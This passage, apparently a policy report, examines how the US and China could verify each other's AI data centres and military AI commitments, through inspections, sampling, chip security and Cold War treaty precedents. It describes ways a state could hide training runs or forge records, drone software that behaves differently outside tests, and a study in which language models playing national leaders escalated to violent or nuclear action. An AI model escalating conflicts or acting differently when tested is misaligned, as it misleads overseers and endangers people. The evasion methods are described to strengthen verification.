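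The rival could also use a military power source. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, enough to run a very large cluster without a grid connection. That figure comes from American ships, and China has not yet put a nuclear-powered carrier into service. A reactor on land would have to be built and cooled, and foreign agencies already watch for new reactors.

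Distributed training is probably the most serious difficulty. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes work by Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed to train a model across separate sites by a factor of about 100. If the method works at full scale, a state could replace one site of 100,000 chips with 20 sites of 5,000. Each would draw roughly 6.5 to 10 megawatts, and the satellite classifier was reliable only above 10 megawatts.

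But 20 sites also give an agency 20 chances to find one. If it has a 5 per cent chance of finding each site and the chances are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all the sites use the same disguise, the chances are not independent, and every site may stay hidden. An agency that found only one site would think the project was a twentieth of its real size, unless it realised that the site was part of a network.

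A large staff makes a project harder to keep secret, but by less than it seems. Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people, and Western governments underestimated it for more than 15 years. Many AI researchers have studied or worked abroad, so a secret AI project might leak sooner. But a training run can finish in a few months, so a leak three years later would come too late to prepare for the model.

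Even if the agency finds the right data centre, it may not be able to tell that a military project is using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts for its computers. Epoch AI knows who owns the chips and roughly which types they are, but it labels its best guess at the user, Google DeepMind, "speculative". A Chinese military project inside a civilian data centre of that size would not need to hide the building, the power supply or most of the staff, so the agency could photograph the site every week without detecting the project.

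## Verifying data centres by agreement

Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are doing. If two rival governments agreed to check each other's AI work, inspectors could go inside, count the chips and verify the owner's records. No such agreement exists, but researchers have worked out in some detail how one might operate.

Baker and colleagues' two tasks are to check what a state has declared and to check that it has left out nothing large. A state could cheat on each in two ways. It could lie about a declared job, for instance by recording the training of a cyber-attack model as weather forecasting, or describe the job truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rules. It could hide computing by running unrecorded jobs at a declared data centre or by running jobs at an undeclared site.

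A cheating state would choose whichever method was hardest to detect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false records, 90 per cent of recorded jobs that break the rules, 80 per cent of unrecorded jobs and 30 per cent of undeclared sites. The state would build an undeclared site, and the inspectors would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. Checking the records more thoroughly would not raise that chance.

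Baker and colleagues' checks cover only large-scale computing, so they could expose a secret frontier model but would miss an army running a downloaded model on a few servers.

### One data centre, from chip count to verdict

Suppose a Chinese company declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and American inspectors come to check it, while Chinese inspectors do the same in Texas.

Inspectors start with the chips. The company lists every chip, and the inspectors check the list against a random sample of racks. Ideally, they also track a sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, so that the company can't secretly move chips to another site. They can also check the data centre's design for hidden rooms, including during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants. Chips bought before the agreement are harder to trace, and smuggled ones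 may have no accurate records.

Next, the inspectors need a record of what the chips do. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from MIRI, proposes network taps, simple devices that copy the data passing along a data centre's cables. These records contain trade secrets and customers' data, so they stay with the company. The inspectors get only a hash of each record, a short code computed from it. Nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash, but any change to the record would change the hash, so the company can't rewrite its records later without being found out.

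Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask the company to produce the matching records. The company loads these onto computers in a sealed room with no outside connection. The computers check each record against its hash and rerun all or part of the job. If a record contains a model's answer to a question, rerunning that model should give roughly the same answer. The inspectors receive only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", in a form both sides agreed beforehand.

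A truthful record can still describe forbidden work, so the computers would also test the model, for example to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Baker and colleagues note that such tests are still limited.

Either side could have tampered with any chip it made, so it is hard to find computers that both will trust. Baker and colleagues would have the inspectors supply and run the machines, while the company controls the room and everything that leaves it. Cankaya tries to avoid digital chips that both sides must trust, leaving only some analogue parts, which are simple enough to inspect. Each side would rely on its own very simple devices, and several different machines would repeat the same calculation so that the two sides could compare the results.

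To steal the company's model, the inspectors would have to get it out of the room. The company can shield the room against radio signals, search people as they leave and wipe the computers' memory afterwards. Someone could still bribe a guard, but companies already run that risk in their own data centres.

The company might also try to forge a record that passes the check. For example, it could invent a training history in which every sampled step reproduces correctly, even though the training never happened. Baker and colleagues list developing better tests for such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

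### What 300 random checks can find

Suppose the data centre records 100,000 jobs in a month and 1 per cent of the records are false. A single random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a true record. The chance of that happening 300 times in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If a share f of the records is false and the inspectors check n of them, the formula is:

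chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

How well the checks work depends heavily on the share of false records. The total number of jobs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks would work about as well on 10 million jobs.

| Share of records that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
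| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

A cheat could exploit this by hiding one large training run among 100,000 small jobs, where 300 random checks would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of selecting it. Inspectors should therefore sample chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) instead of jobs. If that run took up 20 per cent of the chip-hours, 14 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of selecting it at least once.

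These figures assume that checking a false record always reveals that it is false. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching a 1 per cent fraud with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

A random memory fault or a mistake in the checking software can also make an honest job fail a check. If 1 per cent of honest jobs failed, 300 checks at an innocent site would produce at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. Perfect checks would find a false record at the cheating site just as often, so inspectors would have to investigate each failure before accusing anyone. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce false alarms every day.

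Inspectors cannot find unrecorded jobs by sampling the records. Suppose the company runs 5,000 secret jobs and leaves them off the list. The inspectors could check all 100,000 recorded jobs, find every record true and still know nothing about the other 5,000. Network taps would make this harder to hide because they record traffic automatically, but they could miss a job that runs within a single server or on chips that the inspectors do not know about.

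The inspectors therefore also need to account for the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours. If the recorded jobs add up to 6.5 million, 700,000 are missing. The chips may have been idle or broken during that time, and power meters can help check this because busy chips use more electricity. H100s working at 40 per cent utilisation for the missing chip-hours would have performed about 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek's R1.

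The company could hide the gap by overstating how long its recorded jobs took. To catch this, the inspectors need to know how long a well-run job should take, which Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem. Measurement error also leaves room to cheat. If the inspectors can account for chip time only to within 5 per cent, this data centre could hide the work of 500 chips. Across 2 million declared chips, the same margin would be 100,000 chips, enough to train a model the size of Grok 3 in 100 days if the state could spread the work over many sites.

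### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. In principle, each layer could do both of the inspectors' tasks on its own, so if one fails, the others may still catch a violation.

One layer uses **security features in the AI chips**. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip keep a signed record of its work. Confidential computing lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's data. These features give verifiers the most direct view of what a chip is doing, because with the other layers they have to infer it from the outside.

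Manufacturers could also make chips that stop working properly unless they regularly receive permission from the inspectors. A chip diverted to a secret site would soon become useless. But a state that accepted such chips would give its rival a way to shut down its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the inspectors see each permission but not refuse it.

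The main weakness of chip-based monitoring is that its security can be broken. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. A government that controls the chip's designer or factory could do much more.

**Network taps** are separate devices, examined by both sides, that copy the data moving between chips, so they are useful if someone has tampered with the chips. But they reveal little if the data is encrypted and the company withholds the key. According to Baker and colleagues, tapping all the traffic between chips would mean redesigning some of the hardware around the chips. Cankaya instead wants taps that fit existing hardware, and would use recomputation to check whether the recorded jobs explain the traffic.

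**Analogue sensors**, which measure things like power and temperature, still work when the taps cannot read the data. They can show that chips are busy when the records list them as idle. The sensors are less precise than the chips' own records, so a small job can fall within the measurement error and go undetected.

The other three layers rely on people. A **whistleblower programme** could let employees see some of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly and earn rewards for reporting violations. A technician who has worked in an unlisted server hall could then report it even if the company has got past every device. **Interviews** may expose a violation that employees are trying to hide, because they have to keep their stories consistent. **National intelligence** can continue even if the state expels the inspectors.

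Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Defeating the technical layers of verification would also involve potential witnesses, such as factory staff who would notice a change to a chip's design. But a state could use a small team that it vets and watches closely, and it will need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering.

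Like search methods, verification layers can fail together. If six independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98 per cent of the time. But the three technical layers all monitor AI chips, so they would all miss a model trained on thousands of consumer devices. If the technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, the chance of catching a violation would drop to 75 per cent.

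Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. In the simple model that Cankaya uses, cheating is not worthwhile if the detection probability multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would gain 20 by cheating and lose 100 by getting caught, a detection probability above 20 per cent is enough. But a government that expected a secret AI system to win a war might think the gain worth almost any penalty.

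### Which parts exist

An agreement signed next month would have to start with people, because most of the technical parts are not ready.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Governments and inspectors already use all three | Evidence of how often they would catch a hidden AI project |
| Chip security features | Chip companies have released or announced versions | Designs that could resist a hostile government |
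| Recomputing a sample | Research methods | Reliable tests for forged records |
| Network taps | Designs, including one that could use parts already on sale | Taps that both sides have tested and accepted |
| Power and heat sensors | Possibly suitable devices | A good estimate of what an honest job should use |
| Sealed rooms for checking records | Proposals | A room that two rival governments would both trust |

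This kind of confidential checking has been tried at least once on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software, to run safety tests on a model without exposing confidential information. Britain and an American company are on much friendlier terms than Washington and Beijing, so the trial did not test the system against a hostile government.

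Baker and colleagues propose developing and piloting the technical parts first, then having world-class teams try to defeat them, and only then manufacturing them in large numbers. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until this work has made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people would need relatively little preparation.

Cankaya aims to design a system that governments could install in weeks or months, and invites specialists to point out mistakes in the draft. Cankaya notes that AI hardware has lead times of years, so chips with new built-in monitors would take longer.

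Little money has gone into this research. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for monitoring devices attached to AI chips, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider group of hardware methods.

The US Congress is considering a simpler kind of chip monitoring. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, the Chip Security Act would require exported advanced chips to have a way of tracking their location. A House committee passed it in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill includes a version of it. Location tracking could expose smuggled chips, but it would not show what the chips were computing.

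American tracking would also cover only chips that the United States controls. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own. If China succeeds, the tracking will cover a shrinking share of its hardware.

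### Demanding entry to a suspected site

In a challenge inspection, one state demands entry to a place that another state has not declared. Inspectors need a reason to choose that place, and the reason often comes from a national intelligence agency. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

North Korea is the best-known precedent. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, and the following month announced that it would leave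 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Together, the samples and photographs gave the inspectors good reason to visit a specific place, but the inspectors did not get in. Outsiders spent years arguing about how much plutonium North Korea had hidden, and the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

An AI agreement could work the same way. American analysts might notice far too much cooling equipment in photographs of a supposed cold store, give the photographs to the inspectors and ask them to demand entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could make a refusal to cooperate a violation.

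Refusal still does not prove that a state has a hidden programme, because an innocent government may have other military secrets in the building. If 90 per cent of states with a hidden data centre would refuse, and 30 per cent of states without one would too, a refusal should raise the estimated probability that a state has a hidden data centre from, say, 20 per cent to 43 per cent.

Inspectors would also have to move quickly. Nuclear material can leave traces for years, but 10,000 AI chips fit in 1,250 eight-chip servers, which a state could take away in lorries. Inspectors could not tell from an empty hall what the chips had computed. Transformers and cooling equipment would be harder to remove, and satellites might spot the lorries.

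Governments may hesitate to use a right to demand inspections even when they have one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no state requested one in the first 25 years. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

Baker and colleagues treat inspections of suspected sites as a supplement to the six layers. They doubt that inspectors could find well-hidden data centres, or a project spread over many small ones. Talking to employees and tracking chips could reveal such a project even if nobody had found the buildings.

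### Objections and replies

A faulty device could lead to a false accusation and end the agreement. Cankaya raises this risk, citing the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing beforehand what to do about an anomaly. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific problem, and only later demand a temporary pause or partial penalties. This only works if inspectors can eventually tell a fault from cheating, because treating every anomaly as a fault would give cheats an easy excuse.

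**Exemptions for military data centres** are harder to deal with. Governments will want to keep inspectors out of them, but a state could put a secret frontier model in any data centre that the agreement exempts. As a compromise, inspectors could count the chips without checking the jobs they run, and the agreement could limit how many chips each state can exempt. The limit would cap the size of a secret model but wouldn't prevent a state from training one. Even 20,000 exempt H100s could perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.

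A state may also fear that declaring its data centres will give its rival a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite a similar risk.

Companies will object that inspectors could steal **commercial secrets**. Hashes and pass-or-fail results limit what inspectors learn, but they also make it hard to investigate anything unexpected. Human experts could look more closely if they saw intermediate results, but they would also learn more secrets. Baker and colleagues, citing a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and others, mention physically isolating volunteer experts while they do this work as one remedy. AI systems, whose memory the company could wipe afterwards, might eventually do the work instead, but nobody knows when they will be reliable enough.

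The cost of verification depends heavily on the method. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For the same 4 million chips, those limits would be $12 billion and $1.2 billion. This approach might still require making and installing millions of devices, and nobody has yet shown that a working system would cost so little.

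Perhaps the biggest obstacle is lack of political will, which technical research can do little to change. An agreement would also need the support of other countries with large data centres, because Chinese and American companies could otherwise rent computing there. Baker and colleagues argue that a serious AI incident could change governments' minds quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear weapons. Such a crisis would leave little time to test verification tools, so there is good reason to develop them now, although the possibility of a crisis doesn't make an agreement likely in the near future.

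### Where the US-China AI dialogue stands

The United States and China are now discussing AI risks, but they have not announced any talks on inspecting each other's data centres. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

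*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Beijing announcements of their AI dialogue. Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions verification. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and Beijing said in November.

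The incident channel would depend on each government reporting what it knows. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. For example, they might have to notify each other if an AI agent broke into websites in the other country.

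Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main US federal testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

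Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he wanted the two sides to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. Comparing test methods could help with later verification, but it would not let either side check what the other had built.

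At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, and that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled. According to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

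The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's report of his remarks, he did not explain how either country would check this. Counting chips and recomputing jobs at a data centre would not show whether an officer had approved a strike, so the commitment would need other checks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

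## Verifying military AI systems and commitments

An agreement about what AI weapons may do, such as a rule that a person must approve every strike, needs different checks from an agreement about chips. Inspectors can return to a data centre because it stays in one place, but a military drone moves, its computer may fit in one hand, and its owner can change its behaviour by loading a new file.

Suppose two countries agree that their armed drones will attack only targets that an officer has approved. Inspectors visit an air base, pick ten drones and watch all ten wait for approval. The rest of the fleet may look identical but run different software. As soon as the inspectors leave, the air force may also install software that lets the drones attack without approval.

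Inspectors could take a hash of the approved software and check that the software on every drone matches it. But they would have to trust the equipment that reads the software, and a match doesn't show what the software does. They would also need a new hash after every legitimate update, and updates could be frequent in wartime. Ukrainian drone makers, for example, have had to change their software within weeks to keep up with Russian jamming.

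Testing would help, but a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try. Even 300 random trials without a forbidden attack would show only that such attacks are probably rare in similar situations. A drone that stops waiting for approval when it loses its radio link would pass all 300 trials if the link worked every time. A programmer could also add such a condition on purpose. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares such a hidden condition to malware that stays inactive in a test environment and attacks once it reaches a real target.

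The owner may not know what its own system will do either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes an experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old, and simulated crises differ from real ones. But a government that had run a few trials and seen no nuclear strikes could have given inspectors a false assurance in good faith.

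### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

Cold War inspectors also had to distinguish weapons that looked much alike. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. That included the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to keep assembling SS-25s at Votkinsk, in a factory that had also assembled SS-20s, and to station some at former SS-20 bases. American negotiators worried that an SS-25's sealed canister might contain an SS-20.

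The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, describes the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles as having physically similar first stages, canisters of similar size and weight, and similar railcars to carry them from the factory. But the SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

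Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gates day and night, but they could not go inside. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and use an X-ray scanner to see the missile in its canister. They could also choose a missile at random and have its canister opened eight times a year.

At the bases, the missiles carried warheads, so inspectors could also measure neutrons. An SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 had one, so their neutron patterns differed. In the summer of 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, American inspectors measured both types to set a benchmark, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. If a later reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. Otherwise the Soviets had to open the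 canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could have one randomly chosen canister at the site opened.

Even these checks caused a serious dispute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials objected in early 1990 to the X-ray scanner's safety procedures and to the way it stored data on magnetic tape. On 9 March they moved a missile out of the American compound without a scan. The inspectors had the canister opened instead. One of them described in The Moscow Times (2015) how they shone torches along the missile and saw three stages. Two more missiles left that day without a scan, and the American secretary of state protested. By the end of the month the two sides had agreed on new procedures, and the scanner was working.

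After a later dispute over another missile, they narrowed the right to image a canister's contents to "selective imaging". NIPP's *From the Archives* (2026), which is critical of arms control, treats this as a treaty amendment that the US Senate never approved.

Software has no physical feature comparable to the third stage or the extra warheads. An air force can remove a drone's approval step by sending it a message, and the drone's weight and shape will stay the same. Washington and Moscow had also agreed on what made a missile an SS-20, but governments have not agreed on how much a drone may do by itself before it counts as autonomous.

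The dispute that ended the INF Treaty is a closer parallel. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and left the treaty in 2019. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in The Moscow Times (2017), thought the missile was probably a longer-range version of a permitted one and used the same type of launcher. The treaty banned missiles based on their range, which inspectors couldn't determine from the outside of a launcher. The United States could at least watch Russia's flight tests, whereas an air force can test new targeting software indoors.

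### Proposals for military AI

Fujimoto and Benz want rivals to agree on which parts of a military AI system they will show each other, such as the trained weights, code, training data and logs, with protections for secrets. Inspectors could then test the model in far more situations than they could stage on an airfield, and search the logs for unapproved attacks. They would still have to confirm that the drones carried the same model. They also cannot predict a model's behaviour by examining its weights, because the methods are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence.

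Another proposal would limit compute only for military AI. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that extra compute raises the danger more predictably in military systems than in general ones, and they call for research on this. Even if they are right, a civilian company could train a large model and give it to the army. Only the army's later adjustments would then count towards the limit, and those might take a few chips and a few days.

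They also recommend tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning restrictions that later training can't easily remove from a model. These are most useful when a developer gives its model to someone else, because a state that builds its own model can keep an earlier copy without them.

All three proposals would make some kinds of cheating harder, and they would be more useful if inspectors could connect a tested model to a deployed weapon. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for a formal agreement and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits.

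### Why a state might refuse inspectors

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states could not verify rules for data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, it rates verification as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same five years. It concludes that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, face severe political challenges as well as technical ones.

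These ratings are expert judgements, and the report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions. The ratings concern detailed rules about how a weapon behaves, and a simple limit on the number of large drones might be easier to accept.

The political difficulty is that an inspector learns more than whether a state is cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information to attack. Ignoring the lower weight that states give to later gains, their condition for deterring a state from secretly arming is:

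[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects a secret programme in a given period, and λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period. S is the most the other side can offer as a reward for complying, G is the gain from a successful programme, and k is the programme's cost. The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating, because it forfeits the reward if inspectors catch it or the new weapon becomes obvious. The right side is its expected gain.

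As an invented example, if λ is 20 per cent, S is 25, G is 75 and k is 2, inspectors need at least a 40 per cent chance of detecting the programme. If inspections become dangerous to the inspected state only when that chance reaches 60 per cent, any chance between 40 and 60 per cent would suit both sides. If they become dangerous at 30 per cent, no level of inspection would work.

Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even after it had ended its weapons programmes. Iraq believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The trade-off can become less severe, as it did between the failed first round of INF negotiations and the successful second round.

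The information that proves an AI weapon complies may also be what an enemy needs to counter it. To check when a drone will attack, an expert has to study how it recognises targets and what it does under jamming. Anyone who knows this can also work out how to hide from the drone. Baker and colleagues' sealed room, which reports only a pass or a fail, could limit how much of this information gets out. But inspectors would still have to visit the airfield to check that the drones were using the software that had passed.

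Drones also fall into what *Dual Use Deception* calls a "dead zone", where the military technology is hard to distinguish from its civilian version and both are widely used. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and put five in this zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Among these, only biological weapons became the subject of an arms control agreement, and that agreement had major verification problems.

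Their main example is the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose too much about other American space systems. Bad relations don't fully explain the failure, because the superpowers signed a missile agreement in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987.

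Five technologies are too few to prove that an agreement on drones is impossible. A technology can also leave the dead zone. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Once the Soviets moved their missiles into silos, American analysts could tell them from space rockets, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Large military drones may likewise come to look different from civilian ones, although their appearance would not reveal their software.

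### What inspectors could check

A modest agreement could rely on things that people can count, read or watch. The table compares five of them.

| Check | What it could help rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of drones | A larger force than declared at the bases visited | Hidden drones, and the software on the declared ones |
| Human approval steps | A standard version with no approval step | A secret mode, or officers who approve without thinking |
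| Test records | A complete lack of testing for an agreed danger | Forged records, untried situations and later updates |
| Incident reports | Silence about an accident that the rival noticed | Accidents that no outsider saw |
| Exercises | A force that practises only fully autonomous attacks | Different software or orders in a war |

**Counting drones** is the closest equivalent to the INF inspections. A limit of 1,000 drones would cap the damage they could do, whatever software they ran. Counting suits large aircraft such as those China paraded in 2025, but small drones are harder to count because armies can buy them in shops.

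**Approval logs** are most useful if they include times. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each, and is probably relying on the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments define which decisions people must make.

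**Test records** can also reveal neglect. If an army has no record of testing its drones with the radio link cut, it probably doesn't know what they will do when an enemy jams them.

**Incident reports** do little to reveal hidden weapons, but they can prevent retaliation. If a drone crosses a border and fires, a prompt explanation may persuade the other side that it was an accident. Fujimoto and Benz point out that a government may be unable to explain an AI failure convincingly or guarantee that it won't happen again. They want rivals to agree on how to communicate about such failures before deploying autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

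**Watching exercises** has a Cold War precedent. Under a 1986 agreement signed in Stockholm, European and North American states announced large military exercises in advance and invited foreign observers to the biggest. Observers at a drone exercise could see how many aircraft each officer supervised and what crews did when they lost contact with one. Soldiers tend to fight as they have practised, so this would be decent evidence of how they normally operate.

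A ministry could forge its approval logs and test records to match each other, so inspectors would learn more by comparing either with evidence from outside the ministry, such as their own notes from an exercise.

### American and Chinese promises of human control

After President Biden met President Xi in Lima in November 2024, the White House said both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account made the same point. The statement covers that decision, but not the warning systems and analysis that inform it.

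That omission matters because a person can make the decision and still follow a faulty machine. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and correctly reported a false alarm, which had been caused by sunlight on clouds. If he had believed the system and Soviet leaders had then ordered a strike, their decision would also have satisfied the 2024 wording.

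The commitment of November 2026 is broader but less clear. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes three versions of it from one television interview with Bessent, who uses "SI" to mean AI. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

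The first version could cover every drone strike. The third might only require a general to approve the start of a campaign, after which software could choose thousands of targets. Bessent also did not explain whether "involved" meant choosing a target, approving it or only being able to cancel the attack.

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which is that the countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and does not mention military decisions. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September. Bessent may have described a private understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have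 made Xi's general phrase sound more specific than it was.

Neither the 2024 statement nor the 2026 one included a way to verify it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major. According to CBS News, Trump had already given one reason in September for keeping American AI closed to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

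A promise without checks can still be useful if neither side gains much by breaking it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a weak temptation to cheat requires less monitoring. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a software fault to start a nuclear war, so the 2024 promise is fairly believable. But there is still some temptation to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, though it reportedly kept duty officers in the chain.

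The temptation is stronger in conventional war. A drone that has to wait for approval may lose to one that does not, and it becomes useless if the enemy cuts its radio link. A government could sincerely make the 2026 promise and still abandon it in the first week of fighting.

Promises can also change behaviour inside a government. An officer can cite a promise when refusing to buy a weapon without an approval step, and diplomats can ask the other side what its version means. Legislators can turn a promise into law. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to protect human judgement in American military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

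An analyst should learn little from a rival's promise to keep people in control of its weapons. Suppose that 90 per cent of states that intend to keep such a promise would make it, and so would 80 per cent of those that don't. If the analyst thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the rival would do as it promised, hearing the promise should raise that to about 53 per cent. An invitation to watch the rival's drone crews train should raise it more, because a state that planned to cheat would be less likely to offer one.

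## Writing a national assessment that separates evidence from assumption

A national assessment is a government's formal written judgement of another state's capabilities and intentions. A minister who has never read about chip counts or satellite searches may act on this document alone, so it has to show which statements rest on evidence and which are the analysts' assumptions.

### What governments publish now

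In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its annual unclassified threat assessment, which has about a page on AI and mentions it again in the section on China. The table sorts the main claims.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Probability word | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the most capable competitor in AI | Capability | None | None |
| AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars | Capability (no country named) | None | None |
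| China is driving the adoption of AI at scale | Current activity | None | None |
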